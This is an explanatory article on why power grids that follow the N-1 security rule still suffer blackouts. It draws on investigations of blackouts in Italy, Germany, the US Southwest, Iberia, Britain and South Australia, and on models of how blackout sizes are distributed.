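Investigators disagreed about whether the grid had been secure at 03:00. UCTE, then the association of continental grid operators, concluded in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout in Italy* (2004) that it had been, if the planned response in Italy was taken into account. Italian pumps refilling hydroelectric reservoirs were using more than 3,000 MW, and switching them off would have relieved the Swiss line quickly. The French and Italian energy regulators concluded that the Swiss operators had breached N-1.

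The dispute is about whether operators could count on Italy to respond in time. Someone in Switzerland had to recognize the problem, call another country in the middle of the night and ask for the right action, all within 15 minutes. Italy's pumps gave it ample capacity to respond, but Switzerland asked for less than a tenth of that capacity, and only after most of the 15 minutes had passed.

### Germany, November 2006

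The 2006 disturbance began with a planned line shutdown rather than an equipment failure. A shipyard in northern Germany needed to move a new cruise ship down the river Ems, beneath a high-voltage line with two circuits, and the grid operator E.ON Netz agreed to switch the line off while the ship passed. Engineers planned to do this in the early hours of November 5, when the grid would be carrying less power, but the shipyard then asked to move it to the previous evening.

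E.ON Netz agreed, but told its neighbors of the new time only a few hours before the ship was due. The operators had already arranged to limit trade between Germany and the Netherlands during the original period, and under the market's rules it was too late to do the same for the evening. Just before the switching, E.ON Netz's staff calculated the flows that would result and found no overload. They judged from experience that the grid would be secure, without simulating the loss of a further line, according to UCTE's *Final Report: System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* (2007).

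They were wrong. With the river crossing out of service, a line between E.ON Netz and its neighbor RWE was so heavily loaded that its loss would start a cascade. RWE's relay on the line was also set to trip at a lower current than E.ON Netz's, and E.ON Netz's staff did not account for the difference.

As the flow rose toward RWE's limit, E.ON Netz's staff connected two busbars in a substation without time to run a simulation. They expected this to reduce the current slightly, but the current rose, and the line tripped about two seconds later, at 22:10. Within half a minute the continental grid had split into three parts.

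The western part had too little generation, and its frequency fell to about 49 cycles per second. Automatic load shedding stopped the fall and prevented a complete blackout. Operators reconnected the three parts within 40 minutes, and most customers had power again within two hours. UCTE's report puts the number affected at more than 15 million households, while Capitanescu puts it at 10 million people.

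The operators would probably have seen the danger if they had run a full N-1 calculation before the switching. They could then have waited for the quieter hours in the original plan, which would only have delayed the ship.

### Arizona and California, September 2011

On the hot afternoon of September 8, 2011, a technician at a substation near Yuma, Arizona, missed steps in a switching procedure and tripped a 500-kilovolt line that was a main route for power from Arizona to San Diego. Any reasonable contingency list would have included the loss of this single line, and a secure grid would have stayed within its limits without it.

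Instead, the power moved to smaller lines and transformers to the north and south. Within 40 seconds, an overloaded transformer in California's Imperial Irrigation District tripped, and its twin tripped almost immediately afterward. Over the next ten minutes the failures spread, cutting power to San Diego, parts of Arizona and much of northern Baja California. The joint FERC and NERC investigation, *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012), concluded that operators had not been running the grid in a secure N-1 state.

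The grid was insecure largely because the companies' day-ahead studies often left out equipment that belonged to neighbors or ran at less than 100 kilovolts. The Imperial Irrigation District had 92-kilovolt lines that ran in parallel with the main routes, so they took on power when one of those routes failed. A company that did not model these lines could find its own grid secure and still cause an overload on a neighbor's.

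The one useful warning came before the disturbance, when the Imperial Irrigation District's contingency program showed that losing one of the two transformers would overload the other. The district's operator was not watching that screen, and the program had no audible alarm. Even a prompt response to the first line's failure would have come too late, because the transformer tripped within 40 seconds.

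### Why insecure hours go unnoticed

The N-1 check protects the grid only if it uses accurate information about the grid and someone acts on the result. Ohio's operators lacked accurate information, and operators in northern Germany did not run the full check. Swiss operators understood the problem but acted too slowly. In the Southwest, the studies were incomplete and nobody read a correct warning. Congress made reliability standards mandatory after the 2003 blackout, but these four failures show how much compliance depends on software, telephone calls and operators' attention.

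Experience alone is a poor teacher here, because most insecure periods end without any trouble. Suppose that the grid is insecure for half an hour against the loss of one particular line, which fails on average once every five years. Five years contain 43,800 hours, so the chance of failure in that half hour is

0.5 / 43,800, or about 1 in 88,000

An operator who made this mistake every week for 30 years would have only about a 2 percent chance of a blackout, so the practice would look safe to the people in the control room.

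That calculation assumes that failures are independent, which was not true in Ohio or Switzerland. In each place, the loss of the first line pushed power onto others, which heated up and sagged toward untrimmed trees. The second major line failed 24 minutes after the first in Switzerland and 26 minutes after it in Ohio, before NERC's 30-minute deadline had passed. Several failures in a small area are likely to be connected rather than random, according to Commonwealth Associates' chapter.

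NERC tracks how often operators exceed the limits that protect against a cascade over a wide area. In 2024 it counted only one case in the United States and Canada that lasted more than 10 minutes, and none that lasted more than 20. These counts are a better measure of how often operators lose the margin and get it back than blackout investigations, which begin with the cases that ended badly.

The count had peaked at 38 in 2019, but the grid had not necessarily become less secure that year. In late 2018 one organization realized that its operators could not always tell when they had exceeded one of these limits, and installed software to identify and track such cases automatically. Its reported count then rose sharply. It has since worked to bring that count down, which accounts for much of the improvement across the continent.

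## Why do grids that pass the check still black out?

Operators can run the N-1 check, act on the result and still have a blackout. On April 28, 2025, advance security calculations for Spain and Portugal had found no violation, yet at 12:33 p.m. the mainland grid of both countries collapsed, cutting off about 31,500 MW of demand. ENTSO-E describes this as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, and the first caused by overvoltage.

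### A mild day with too much voltage

Voltage rises where the grid has more reactive power than its equipment absorbs. A high-voltage line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded, so high voltage mainly occurs on mild days with low demand. Operators can lower the voltage by switching off some of the lightly loaded lines, connecting shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power), or having power plants absorb more.

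Spain was using all of these methods that morning. Rouco (2026) calculates in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* that about 35 percent of the 400-kilovolt network in the center and south was out of service at 9:00, mostly because operators had opened lines to hold voltage down.

Spanish rules required nuclear, gas, coal and large hydroelectric plants to adjust how much reactive power they absorbed in response to the local voltage. Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Renewable plants were supplying 82 percent of Spain's generation at 12:30, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025).

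The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten conventional units to control voltage that day. One of them, in the southwest, broke down the evening before, and another unit covered for it overnight. In the morning the operator ran security assessments and concluded that it did not need to replace the broken unit for the rest of the day (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

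### Two oscillations and their cure

Starting at 12:03, power, voltage and frequency across Iberia swung back and forth about 0.6 times a second for nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces this oscillation to a probable control fault at one solar plant in the province of Badajoz. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, with the Iberian generators swinging together against those of central Europe. Voltage at the worst-affected substations swung by about 30 kilovolts.

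Operators responded with measures the Spanish and French companies had agreed on in advance. They reconnected lines, cut exports to France, and switched the direct-current link between the countries to a constant flow. Both oscillations died away, but the measures also spread less power over more lines, which raised the voltage.

The oscillations had also temporarily lowered voltage, so operators disconnected eight shunt reactors between 12:04 and 12:24. When voltage began to rise again, they connected five. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the country's hand-switched reactor capacity was in use. Operators had also asked for another gas plant in Andalusia, but the fastest one available needed an hour and a half to start.

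None of this broke a limit. At 12:30 the main grid was between 410 and 420 kilovolts, and Spain's upper limit was 435.

### Ninety seconds

From 12:32:00 voltage rose almost in a straight line. At one substation it went from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds. During that minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, work out what this did to voltage control. A plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt it produces, so the reduction removed

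500 × 0.2 = 100 Mvar

of absorption just when the grid needed more.

Modern Power Systems, citing ENTSO-E's earlier factual report, says that 208 MW of smaller, distributed wind and solar generation also disconnected in the same minute. Net demand on local networks rose by another 317 MW before the large disconnections began, perhaps because rooftop solar panels had switched off.

| Time | Event |
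|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips, removing 355 MW of generation and 165 Mvar of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current line to France opens |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops and the grid collapses |

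Each plant that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at neighboring plants and tripped their relays. Power also surged in from France to replace the lost generation. Net imports reached 3,807 MW before the phase angle between the two grids grew too wide for them to stay synchronized.

On the day of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds, according to the extract of the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). The European classification treats overvoltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so this didn't count. The oscillations earlier in the day hadn't met any of the criteria either.

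Parts of this sequence are still uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that they could not establish why some units tripped because the plant owners had no fault recordings.

Portugal's transmission grid was back in service at 00:22 the next morning, nearly 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, after nearly 15 and a half hours. About half of Spain's demand had returned by late evening on the day of the collapse, and 99.95 percent by 07:00 the next morning.

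### What operators had calculated

The trade publication Digital Substation correctly states that the system had been N-1 secure that morning by all of the operators' coordination calculations, but Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a summary of the factual report, shows that this finding applied to operational planning. Europe's regional coordination centers, which compare the plans of neighboring grid operators, had found no N-1 violations, no conflicting planned outages, and enough generation to meet demand. *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, from TSCNET, one of the centers, confirms that the conclusions of the centers' own investigation went into the final report.

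Those calculations used a forecast of the grid, so they did not cover its actual state at 12:32, after two oscillations, ten reconnected lines and a series of reactor switchings.

Red Eléctrica was also applying N-1 that morning. From 10:11 it limited renewable output in Extremadura, the region that includes Badajoz, where 727 MW later tripped. The limits were meant to keep a single failure from overloading the remaining lines, but the danger that day was high voltage. Reducing the power on a line protects it from overheating but tends to raise the voltage, so the two dangers call for opposite treatment.

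The operator had calculated how many conventional plants it needed to control voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) explains that the calculation assumed, as on any other day, that every plant would do what the technical rules required. It is harder to establish whether the control room ran a contingency analysis in the last few minutes, and what that would have covered. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a U.S. research institute working for the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, notes that the reports it reviewed did not document which real-time tools the control room had or how they performed.

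### Why the check missed it

A standard contingency program checks voltages on the transmission network, and only after the simulated grid has settled. Albustami and Taha point out that many of the relays in Spain instead measured voltage on the plants' side of a transformer, where it can be too high while the transmission voltage is normal.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that a plant's staff have adjusted its transformer to give 230 kilovolts on the plant's side when the grid is at 395. If the grid rises to 418 kilovolts before anyone readjusts the transformer, the plant's side rises to

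418 × 230 / 395 = 243 kilovolts

A relay set to trip at 242 kilovolts, 10 percent above the nominal 220, will then disconnect the plant, even though a contingency program would show the grid 17 kilovolts below its limit. Red Eléctrica infers that something like this happened in Granada, where the transformer tripped on overvoltage while the transmission side was at 417.9 kilovolts.

Even with accurate readings, operators would have had little margin. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, Spanish generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts. An operator could therefore keep the grid within its voltage limit and still be almost at the point where plants would start to disconnect. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings didn't meet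 the applicable requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs.

The N-1 rule relies on failures being mostly independent, and here they had a common cause. If ten plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of tripping in a given hour, and the trips are independent, the chance that any two trip in the same hour is about 45 in a million, and the chance of losing all ten is negligible. If all ten have relays that trip at about the same voltage, the chance of losing all ten is the chance that the grid reaches that voltage, which could also be 1 in 1,000.

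The planned defense against high voltage was also weaker than the calculation assumed. Conventional plants had to follow their reactive power target only 75 percent of the time, and some did not manage even that. They faced no penalty for missing it. The operator could not see most solar installations under 1 MW, so when their output disappeared, it saw only an unexplained rise in demand.

### One failure or twelve?

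Red Eléctrica argues that the blackout went beyond the N-1 criterion. Its report lists the day's events in order and numbers many of them as successive failures, from the first oscillation (N-1) to the loss of a nuclear plant (N-12).

This way of counting favors the operator. The third item on the list, conventional plants failing to absorb enough reactive power, isn't the loss of a component. Most of the later items are plants that tripped because voltage was already too high. N-1 requires the rest of the grid to cope with a failure, so trips that follow from the first one are evidence that the grid was not secure and can't excuse the operator.

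The Granada transformer was carrying 355 MW, much less than a large nuclear reactor produces. In an earlier presentation, EPRI (2025) judged that Spain and Portugal had enough reserves to cover the loss of two reactors, or 2,000 MW. On an ordinary day, losing the transformer would have been routine. Voltage was also rising for other reasons, and the government's committee found no single failure that could explain the collapse.

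Rouco and colleagues at Comillas university tried to measure how much generation the grid could lose before voltage went out of control. They simulated the grid's state at 12:30 and disconnected renewable plants in the southwest until that happened. At the Carmona substation near Seville, the limit was 1,268 MW. The three main disconnections that the government identified came to 1,635 MW. When the simulation used the dispatch of April 30, with five gas plants running in Andalusia, the limit rose to 2,758 MW. Undoing the line and reactor switching of the last half hour instead raised it to 2,964 MW.

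Endesa and Iberdrola, which own conventional plants that Red Eléctrica accuses of failing in their duties, commissioned the study and supplied its data. Its conclusion that the operator scheduled too few conventional plants suits them. The margins are still informative, because they show that a different schedule could have more than doubled a number that nobody in the control room was calculating. They are also compatible with Red Eléctrica's complaint, since fewer plants would have been enough if those on duty had absorbed more.

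ENTSO-E's panel took no side on who was liable and described a combination of interacting causes. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a second ENTSO-E investigation, published in April 2026, attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to high voltage as well.

### One lightning strike, several losses

Great Britain had a smaller case of linked failures on August 9, 2019. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52. The line's protection worked correctly, and the line was back in service within about 20 seconds. As a single contingency, the strike should have been harmless.

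The brief disturbance upset several generators, however. The Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW because of a flaw in its control system, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant lost 244 MW. Small generators on local networks, whose relays mistook the disturbance for a disconnection from the main grid, accounted for about 150 MW. Together they came to

737 + 244 + 150 = 1,131 MW

Britain's operator was holding about 1,000 MW of fast reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected. The falling frequency then tripped another 350 MW of small generators. The reserve still stopped the fall, but a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped next, removing 210 MW and bringing the total loss to 1,691 MW. Frequency dropped to 48.8 cycles per second, and automatic load shedding cut 5 percent of demand, disconnecting about 1.1 million customers. A last turbine then tripped, which brought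 the total loss to 1,878 MW.

The operator had complied with its security standard, which sized the reserve for the loss of one large plant and treated a line fault and a plant failure as separate contingencies. Adding every possible pair of plants to the list of contingencies would have been expensive and mostly pointless, because the main problem was that these machines could not ride through an ordinary fault.

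### Settings that operators did not know about

In South Australia on September 28, 2016, the missing information was a protective setting in the software of many wind turbines, which limited how many voltage dips they would tolerate in a short period. Tornadoes brought down transmission lines in the north of the state, and the faults caused six voltage dips within about two minutes. The wind farms rode through the first few, but when turbines reached their limit, nine wind farms cut their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

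Replacement power flowed in from the neighboring state of Victoria and overloaded the main connection, which tripped. All of South Australia, about 850,000 customers, lost power.

The Australian Energy Market Operator had not known about the setting, and it was missing from the models the wind farms had supplied. No contingency program using those models could have predicted the loss, however many pairs of failures it tested. Similarly, Ontario's operators didn't know in 1965 at what load their own relays would trip. The Australian problem was easy to fix. Most of the wind farms changed the setting within months, and their turbines could then tolerate more dips.

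### Data centers that leave together

Large loads can also disconnect suddenly. In July 2024 a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, and automatic attempts to restore the line produced six faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data center demand dropped off the grid.

The data centers had switched to their backup supplies to protect their computers. According to NERC's review of the incident, many had controls that count voltage disturbances and, after three within a minute, keep the data center on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. South Australia's wind turbines also counted voltage dips, and in both cases the grid operator didn't know about these controls.

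Losing demand leaves the grid with too much generation, so frequency and voltage rise. The eastern U.S. grid is so large that its frequency rose by only about 0.05 cycles per second, and operators brought the voltage back down by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it. A smaller grid can safely lose less load. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has calculated that it could lose about 2,600 MW at once before frequency rose above 60.4 cycles per second, a limit it set below the level at which generators begin to trip. A few of the largest planned data center campuses could together draw more than that.

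The minimum contingency list in NERC's operating standard covers generators and grid equipment but not customers. NERC has issued a Level 3 alert, the most serious of its three grades, about large computing loads. The alert calls for specific actions and requires companies to report their progress. NERC can issue an alert more quickly than a new standard, but an alert doesn't have the same legal force. ERCOT has proposed requiring large electronic loads to stay connected through voltage dips of a given depth and length, much as generators already must.

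### Deliberate attack

An attacker can deliberately choose the worst combination of failures, so operators can't argue that it is improbable, as they can with equipment faults and storms. In December 2022, attackers shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for several days. Losing either substation alone would have been more manageable.

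N-1 gives some protection against a saboteur who damages one component, but almost none against a saboteur who knows which components back each other up. Physical barriers, spare transformers and secrecy about the weakest points protect the grid better than any change to the dispatch. A schedule that could survive the loss of any two or three substations would be far more expensive, and an attacker could still defeat it by disabling more substations than it was designed to lose.

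### Testing what happens in the first seconds

The most direct response to the Iberian blackout is to simulate relays and controls along with the lines. Dynamic security assessment simulates the grid in the seconds after a failure, before it settles. Some operators, such as PJM, already use it to check that generators stay synchronized. Full simulations are slow, and each one covers only one event and one state of the grid.

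Albustami and Taha propose a faster method for handling overvoltage. For each event, such as a plant trip or the switching of a reactor, their program uses a simplified model to estimate the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short time before the relay would act. It then predicts which relays would trip and which others they would set off. If a fast adjustment of reactive power could prevent these trips, the program finds the cheapest one.

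They tested it on four standard test grids and a 2,000-node artificial grid on which they reproduced the Iberian mechanism, and compared the results with full simulations. The method flagged every event that caused a further trip and never classified a plant as safe that then tripped within the period studied. These are good results for a screening tool, but the artificial grids came with data that Spain's operator lacked. On a real grid, the program would need each relay's setting and location. Where those data are missing, it marks the plant as inconclusive, so operators would at least know where to ask.

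EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout. Security programs typically run every five or ten minutes, so operators in a busy control room can change the grid several times before they see the effect of the first change.

### Giving more plants a duty to control voltage

Other proposals would make the dangerous state less likely. Red Eléctrica wants rules requiring all plants that can control voltage continuously to do so, with penalties if they don't. Most modern wind and solar plants have the technology, but according to the Spanish government's inquiry, the rules for years neither required nor allowed them to use it. The operator also wants plants to spread changes in their scheduled output over ten minutes, because some were completing them in two minutes or less. It also recommends equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically.

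ENTSO-E's recommendations are similar, but also include closer monitoring of oscillations, better-coordinated protection settings and more data from local networks. Digital Substation highlights a common European voltage range of 380 to 420 kilovolts, which would restore some margin between the voltage limit and the level at which plants disconnect.

Since almost immediately after the blackout, Spain's grid operator has applied what the government calls reinforced security standards, and Rouco's figures show more gas plants running in Andalusia. This is preventive security for voltage. Like the N-1 margin on a line, it means paying for plants that the cheapest schedule would leave off.

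Britain and Australia dealt with their gaps partly by widening the list of contingencies. Britain's operator now regularly publishes an assessment of which combined losses are worth holding reserve for, given their cost and likelihood. A national program also paid owners of small generators to change the relay settings that had tripped the generators in 2019. Since 2022, Australian rules have let the operator treat a storm or similar threat as a credible contingency even when nobody can say in advance which equipment it will disable.

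### When the failure is not on the list

Testing larger combinations of failures soon becomes unmanageable. A grid with 5,000 components has millions of possible pairs of failures and about 21 billion possible sets of three. Testing all of them would not have helped in South Australia or Spain, where the deciding factors were settings and control rules that no list of components includes. Many engineers therefore argue that some failures will always get past the check, and that the grid needs defenses that work even when nobody has predicted the cause.

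Automatic load shedding is the main backstop. It responds only to frequency, so it acts the same way whether a lightning strike or a software fault caused the power shortfall. It worked in Britain, where the operator restored normal frequency within about five minutes and all the disconnected customers had power again in under an hour.

Automatic load shedding needs time to act, though. In South Australia, frequency fell so fast after the connection to Victoria tripped that the relays could not disconnect enough customers before the grid collapsed. In Spain, frequency fell from 49 cycles per second, the first threshold for shedding ordinary customers, to 48, the last threshold, in about a second and a half.

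Spain's load shedding also made the underlying voltage problem worse. It first disconnected more than 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants, then industrial customers and local networks. The relays on the transmission grid operated at the right frequencies. But disconnecting demand lightens the load on the lines and raises voltage, so each step pushed more generators toward their overvoltage limits. ENTSO-E recommends updating defense plans to deal with fast voltage changes. One option is to connect reactors automatically, which EPRI describes as effective but not widely used in Spain.

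After a complete collapse, operators rely on the restart plan. Most power plants need electricity to start, so operators begin with neighbors' grids and the few plants that can start without it, build small islands of supply around them, and join the islands together. Spain used lines from France and Morocco as well as its own hydroelectric plants, and had eight islands running by 15:30. Some of the first attempts failed. At 14:34 the line from Morocco tripped, and operators in the south had to start their island again.

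ECO News reports in *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* that the panel's joint leader, Klaus Kaschnitz, called the recovery quite rapid but recommended testing plants that can start without grid power more often. He also recommended telecommunications that keep working for at least 24 hours without grid power, which matter because operators joining two islands need to talk to the plants in both.

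## Does optimizing up to the limit make large blackouts more likely?

A dispatch program minimizes cost, so it often runs the grid exactly at a limit, where a small error in that limit can make the schedule insecure. In the three-node grid's preventive schedule, for example, losing line AB would put all 150 MW from plant A on lines AC and CB, which is exactly their rating.

### An error in a binding limit

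Suppose AC trips at 142.5 MW, 5 percent below its rating, because a tree has grown beneath it. The N-1 test uses the rating, so the schedule still passes. But when AB fails, 150 MW moves onto AC, which trips too. This cascade from a single failure cuts the customers at B off from all of plant A's output.

The error would matter much less if cost played no part in the schedule. If every output from 0 to 150 MW were equally likely, plant A would be above 142.5 MW 5 percent of the time. A schedule that minimizes cost puts it above that level in every hour when the limit binds. Rating one line too low doesn't make up for rating another too high, because it adds cost without protecting the other line. If five limits bind at once, and each is equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low, the chance that none is too high is 1 in 32.

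The usual remedy is to give the program a limit below the rating. With a limit of 135 MW, the schedule costs

135 × $20 + 165 × $50 = $10,950 an hour

This is $450, or 4.3 percent, more than the original $10,500. After the loss of AB, AC would carry 135 MW, 7.5 MW below the level at which it trips. PJM's operators typically use a 5 percent buffer, which would put the limit at 142.5 MW, exactly the level at which AC trips.

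The buffer is worth $450 an hour on a calm day only if the chance of the error is above 30 percent, given the failure rates and the $15 million blackout from the earlier break-even example. In a storm, when AB is ten times as likely to fail, the chance only has to be above 3 percent. No affordable buffer covers the largest errors. In Ohio in 2003, the first major line to hit a tree was carrying only 44 percent of its rating.

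### Why the largest blackouts matter so much

Some researchers think that economic pressure also affects blackout risk over decades, by keeping the whole grid close to the point where failures spread widely. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, start from records of North American blackouts between 1984 and 1998. Larger blackouts were rarer, but the decline approximately followed a power law, in which the relative frequency of blackouts of size s is proportional to

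s^(−a)

Estimates of *a* range from 1.3 to 2.0 for North America and from 1.6 to 1.9 for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites similar estimates from seven years of European outages, 1.7 for undelivered energy and 2.1 for lost power.

If a = 1.6, blackouts above a given size are only about four times as common as blackouts above ten times that size (10^0.6 ≈ 4). If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution, as standard models with independent failures imply, blackouts above the average size would be about 8,000 times as common as blackouts above ten times the average.

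The difference affects the total cost. If cost is proportional to undelivered energy, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 MWh together cost about 2.5 times as much as those of 100 to 1,000 MWh (10^0.4 ≈ 2.5). The same ratio applies to each tenfold increase in size, up to the largest blackout the grid can have, so a few very large blackouts account for most of the cost.

Dobson and colleagues use a simple model to show how loading could produce such a pattern. It has 1,000 identical components, with loads spread evenly between some lower value and 1, the level at which a component fails. Each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on every other component. If loads range from 0.2 to 1, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes is

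1,000 × 0.0004 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

Raising the lower value packs more components close to failure:

| Average load | Further failures per failure | Result after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Cascades die out, and large ones are extremely rare |
| 0.8 | 1 | Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law |
| 0.9 | 2 | All 1,000 components fail 80 percent of the time |

Risk in this model rises sharply once load passes a critical point, where each failure causes one more on average. A far more detailed University of Manchester simulation, with a realistic 1,000-node model of a European grid, also has a critical load at which average blackout size suddenly increases.

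### How a grid can drift back toward stress

Engineers would not deliberately choose to run a grid near such a point. The OPA model, named after the institutions that developed it (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska), shows how a grid could end up there anyway. It repeats these steps for each simulated day:

1. Demand grows by a tiny amount, equivalent to about 2 percent a year, with some random variation.
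2. Each line has a small chance of failing at random.
3. If any line fails, the program redispatches the plants at least cost and sheds load only as a last resort.
4. Each line that was overloaded during this redispatch may now fail too. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no more lines fail.
5. If customers lost power, the model slightly raises the limits of the lines that failed. It also adds generation when spare capacity runs low.

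Growing demand uses up spare line capacity, which makes blackouts more common. Blackouts lead to upgrades, which restore some of that capacity. In one run, the average line loading settled at about 70 percent, although no rule in the model sets that figure. Dobson and colleagues ran the model on a 118-node test grid and an artificial 382-node grid, and the pattern of blackout sizes on both was close to that of North America.

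A later, more demanding comparison, *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, 2019), used three models of the western North American grid, with 1,553, 2,504 and 19,402 nodes. On the two smaller ones, OPA closely matched the recorded blackout sizes and numbers of failed lines. On the largest, the match was very poor because more than half of that grid's lines were in branches with no alternative route. The results matched after the researchers made overloaded branch lines a tenth as likely to fail.

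They had also looked for settings that matched the data on the smallest grid. The good fit therefore shows that growth and upgrades could produce the observed sizes, but it is weaker evidence that they did.

Dobson and colleagues describe a version of OPA in which overloaded lines stayed in service as long as fewer than ten were overloaded, as if operators had become better at handling minor trouble. Small blackouts became rarer, but once the grid had settled into its new long-term pattern, large ones were more common than before. This is probably because fewer blackouts led to fewer upgrades while demand kept growing. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up and makes a huge fire more likely.

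### N-1 over the long term

In the basic OPA model, only a blackout leads to a line upgrade. In *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (2008), Ren, Dobson and Carreras upgraded lines to meet N-1 instead. They listed the ten single-line failures with the greatest impact on the 118-node grid. Before each simulated event, the program tested all ten failures and raised the limit of any line that one of them would have overloaded. They ran 50,000 events and kept the results of the last 30,000, after the grid had settled. About 11 percent of the events ended in load shedding.

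N-1 led to somewhat fewer small blackouts than upgrading lines only after blackouts, but large ones were almost as likely. The N-1 grid also needed about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt served, and its average line loading was about 41 percent lower. The spare capacity was spread unevenly, with some lines running at 10 percent of their limits and others at 95 percent.

Small blackouts became much more common when the list of single failures to check contained only one. Extending the list from ten failures to fifty barely changed the distribution of blackout sizes. Checking more single failures therefore did little to prevent the largest blackouts in this model.

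The experiment tested N-1 as a rule for strengthening lines rather than for choosing the dispatch. Several lines could fail at random at the start of an event, which goes beyond what N-1 covers. The list also stayed the same for the whole run, even as flows changed. The results therefore don't show that operators could safely drop N-1 from the daily schedule, but they suggest that a grid can pass the test year after year without large blackouts becoming much rarer.

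Ren and colleagues point out that real upgrades often lose their safety benefit over time. When a line gets more capacity, traders find it profitable to send more power over it, much as a wider road attracts more traffic.

### Double failures on a cleaner European grid

Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, tested how well an N-1 secure grid withstands two line failures. Their 600-node model of the European grid computes a secure dispatch for every three hours of a year. They simulated about 1.1 billion double line failures for each of several emissions levels. In each simulation, they removed every overloaded line, recalculated the flows and repeated this until no line was overloaded or the grid split into islands.

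An island with too much or too little generation can still survive if its frequency changes slowly enough for automatic defenses to work. The rate of change, in cycles per second per second, is

50 × imbalance / (2 × stored energy)

where the imbalance is in gigawatts and the energy stored in spinning machines is in gigawatt-seconds. An island that is 10 gigawatts short and has 500 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 0.5 cycles per second each second. With 200 gigawatt-seconds, it loses 1.25. Titz and colleagues assumed that any island with a rate above 1 would black out completely.

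One study compared a grid much like today's, with emissions at 58 percent of the 1990 level, to a grid with no emissions. Double failures caused about ten times as many blackouts on the zero-emissions grid, and about 100 times as many blackouts that cut off at least 80 percent of demand. Wind and solar plants provide little inertia from spinning machinery, and many are far from customers, so the lines carry more power over longer distances.

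These figures apply only after two lines have failed at once, which is rare, so they don't forecast how often Europe will black out. The study also treats every pair of lines as equally likely to fail. Its model keeps today's transmission capacity while replacing most of the power plants. Titz and colleagues cite evidence that a high share of wind and solar doesn't necessarily make a grid more vulnerable.

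The proposed remedy, adding 12 lines, is more relevant to N-1. At 20 percent of 1990 emissions, it would bring the number of the most severe blackouts back to today's level and cost about €140 million a year. If a route has an extra line, a double failure that includes one of its lines leaves the grid no worse off than a single failure did before, and the schedule already withstands single failures. But this works only if operators hold the new capacity in reserve. If traders use it, transfers over longer distances may grow and make a later split more severe. European rules generally favor using all available capacity, so keeping some in reserve would significantly change how the market works.

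### Reasons to doubt the drift theory

Other mechanisms can produce very large blackouts. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, trace the power law in blackout sizes to the sizes of cities. When a grid splits, the shortage in each island depends on how much power its customers use, and the largest city may account for most of that use. In U.S. data, city populations and the number of customers affected by blackouts follow similar power laws. When Nesti and colleagues gave their simulated cities more equal populations, the very large blackouts no longer followed a power law.

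They also simulated the German grid and found that even with lines loaded to as much as 90 percent of their emergency limits, about 90 percent of blackouts involved a single break in the network rather than a long chain of separations. If city sizes explain the pattern, blackout statistics are little evidence of whether grids drift toward a critical point.

Their model also gives an idea of how much a margin helps. The chance of a blackout above a given large size is proportional to

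λ^1.37

where λ is the share of emergency capacity that operators allow in normal operation, and 1.37 is the exponent the simulations use for city sizes. Cutting λ from 0.9 to 0.7 would reduce the chance by about 29 percent, provided the grid still broke apart in the same places. Nesti and colleagues consider such improvements modest and suggest that local generation and storage may be a better investment. But since large blackouts cause so much of the total harm, a 29 percent reduction could still be valuable.

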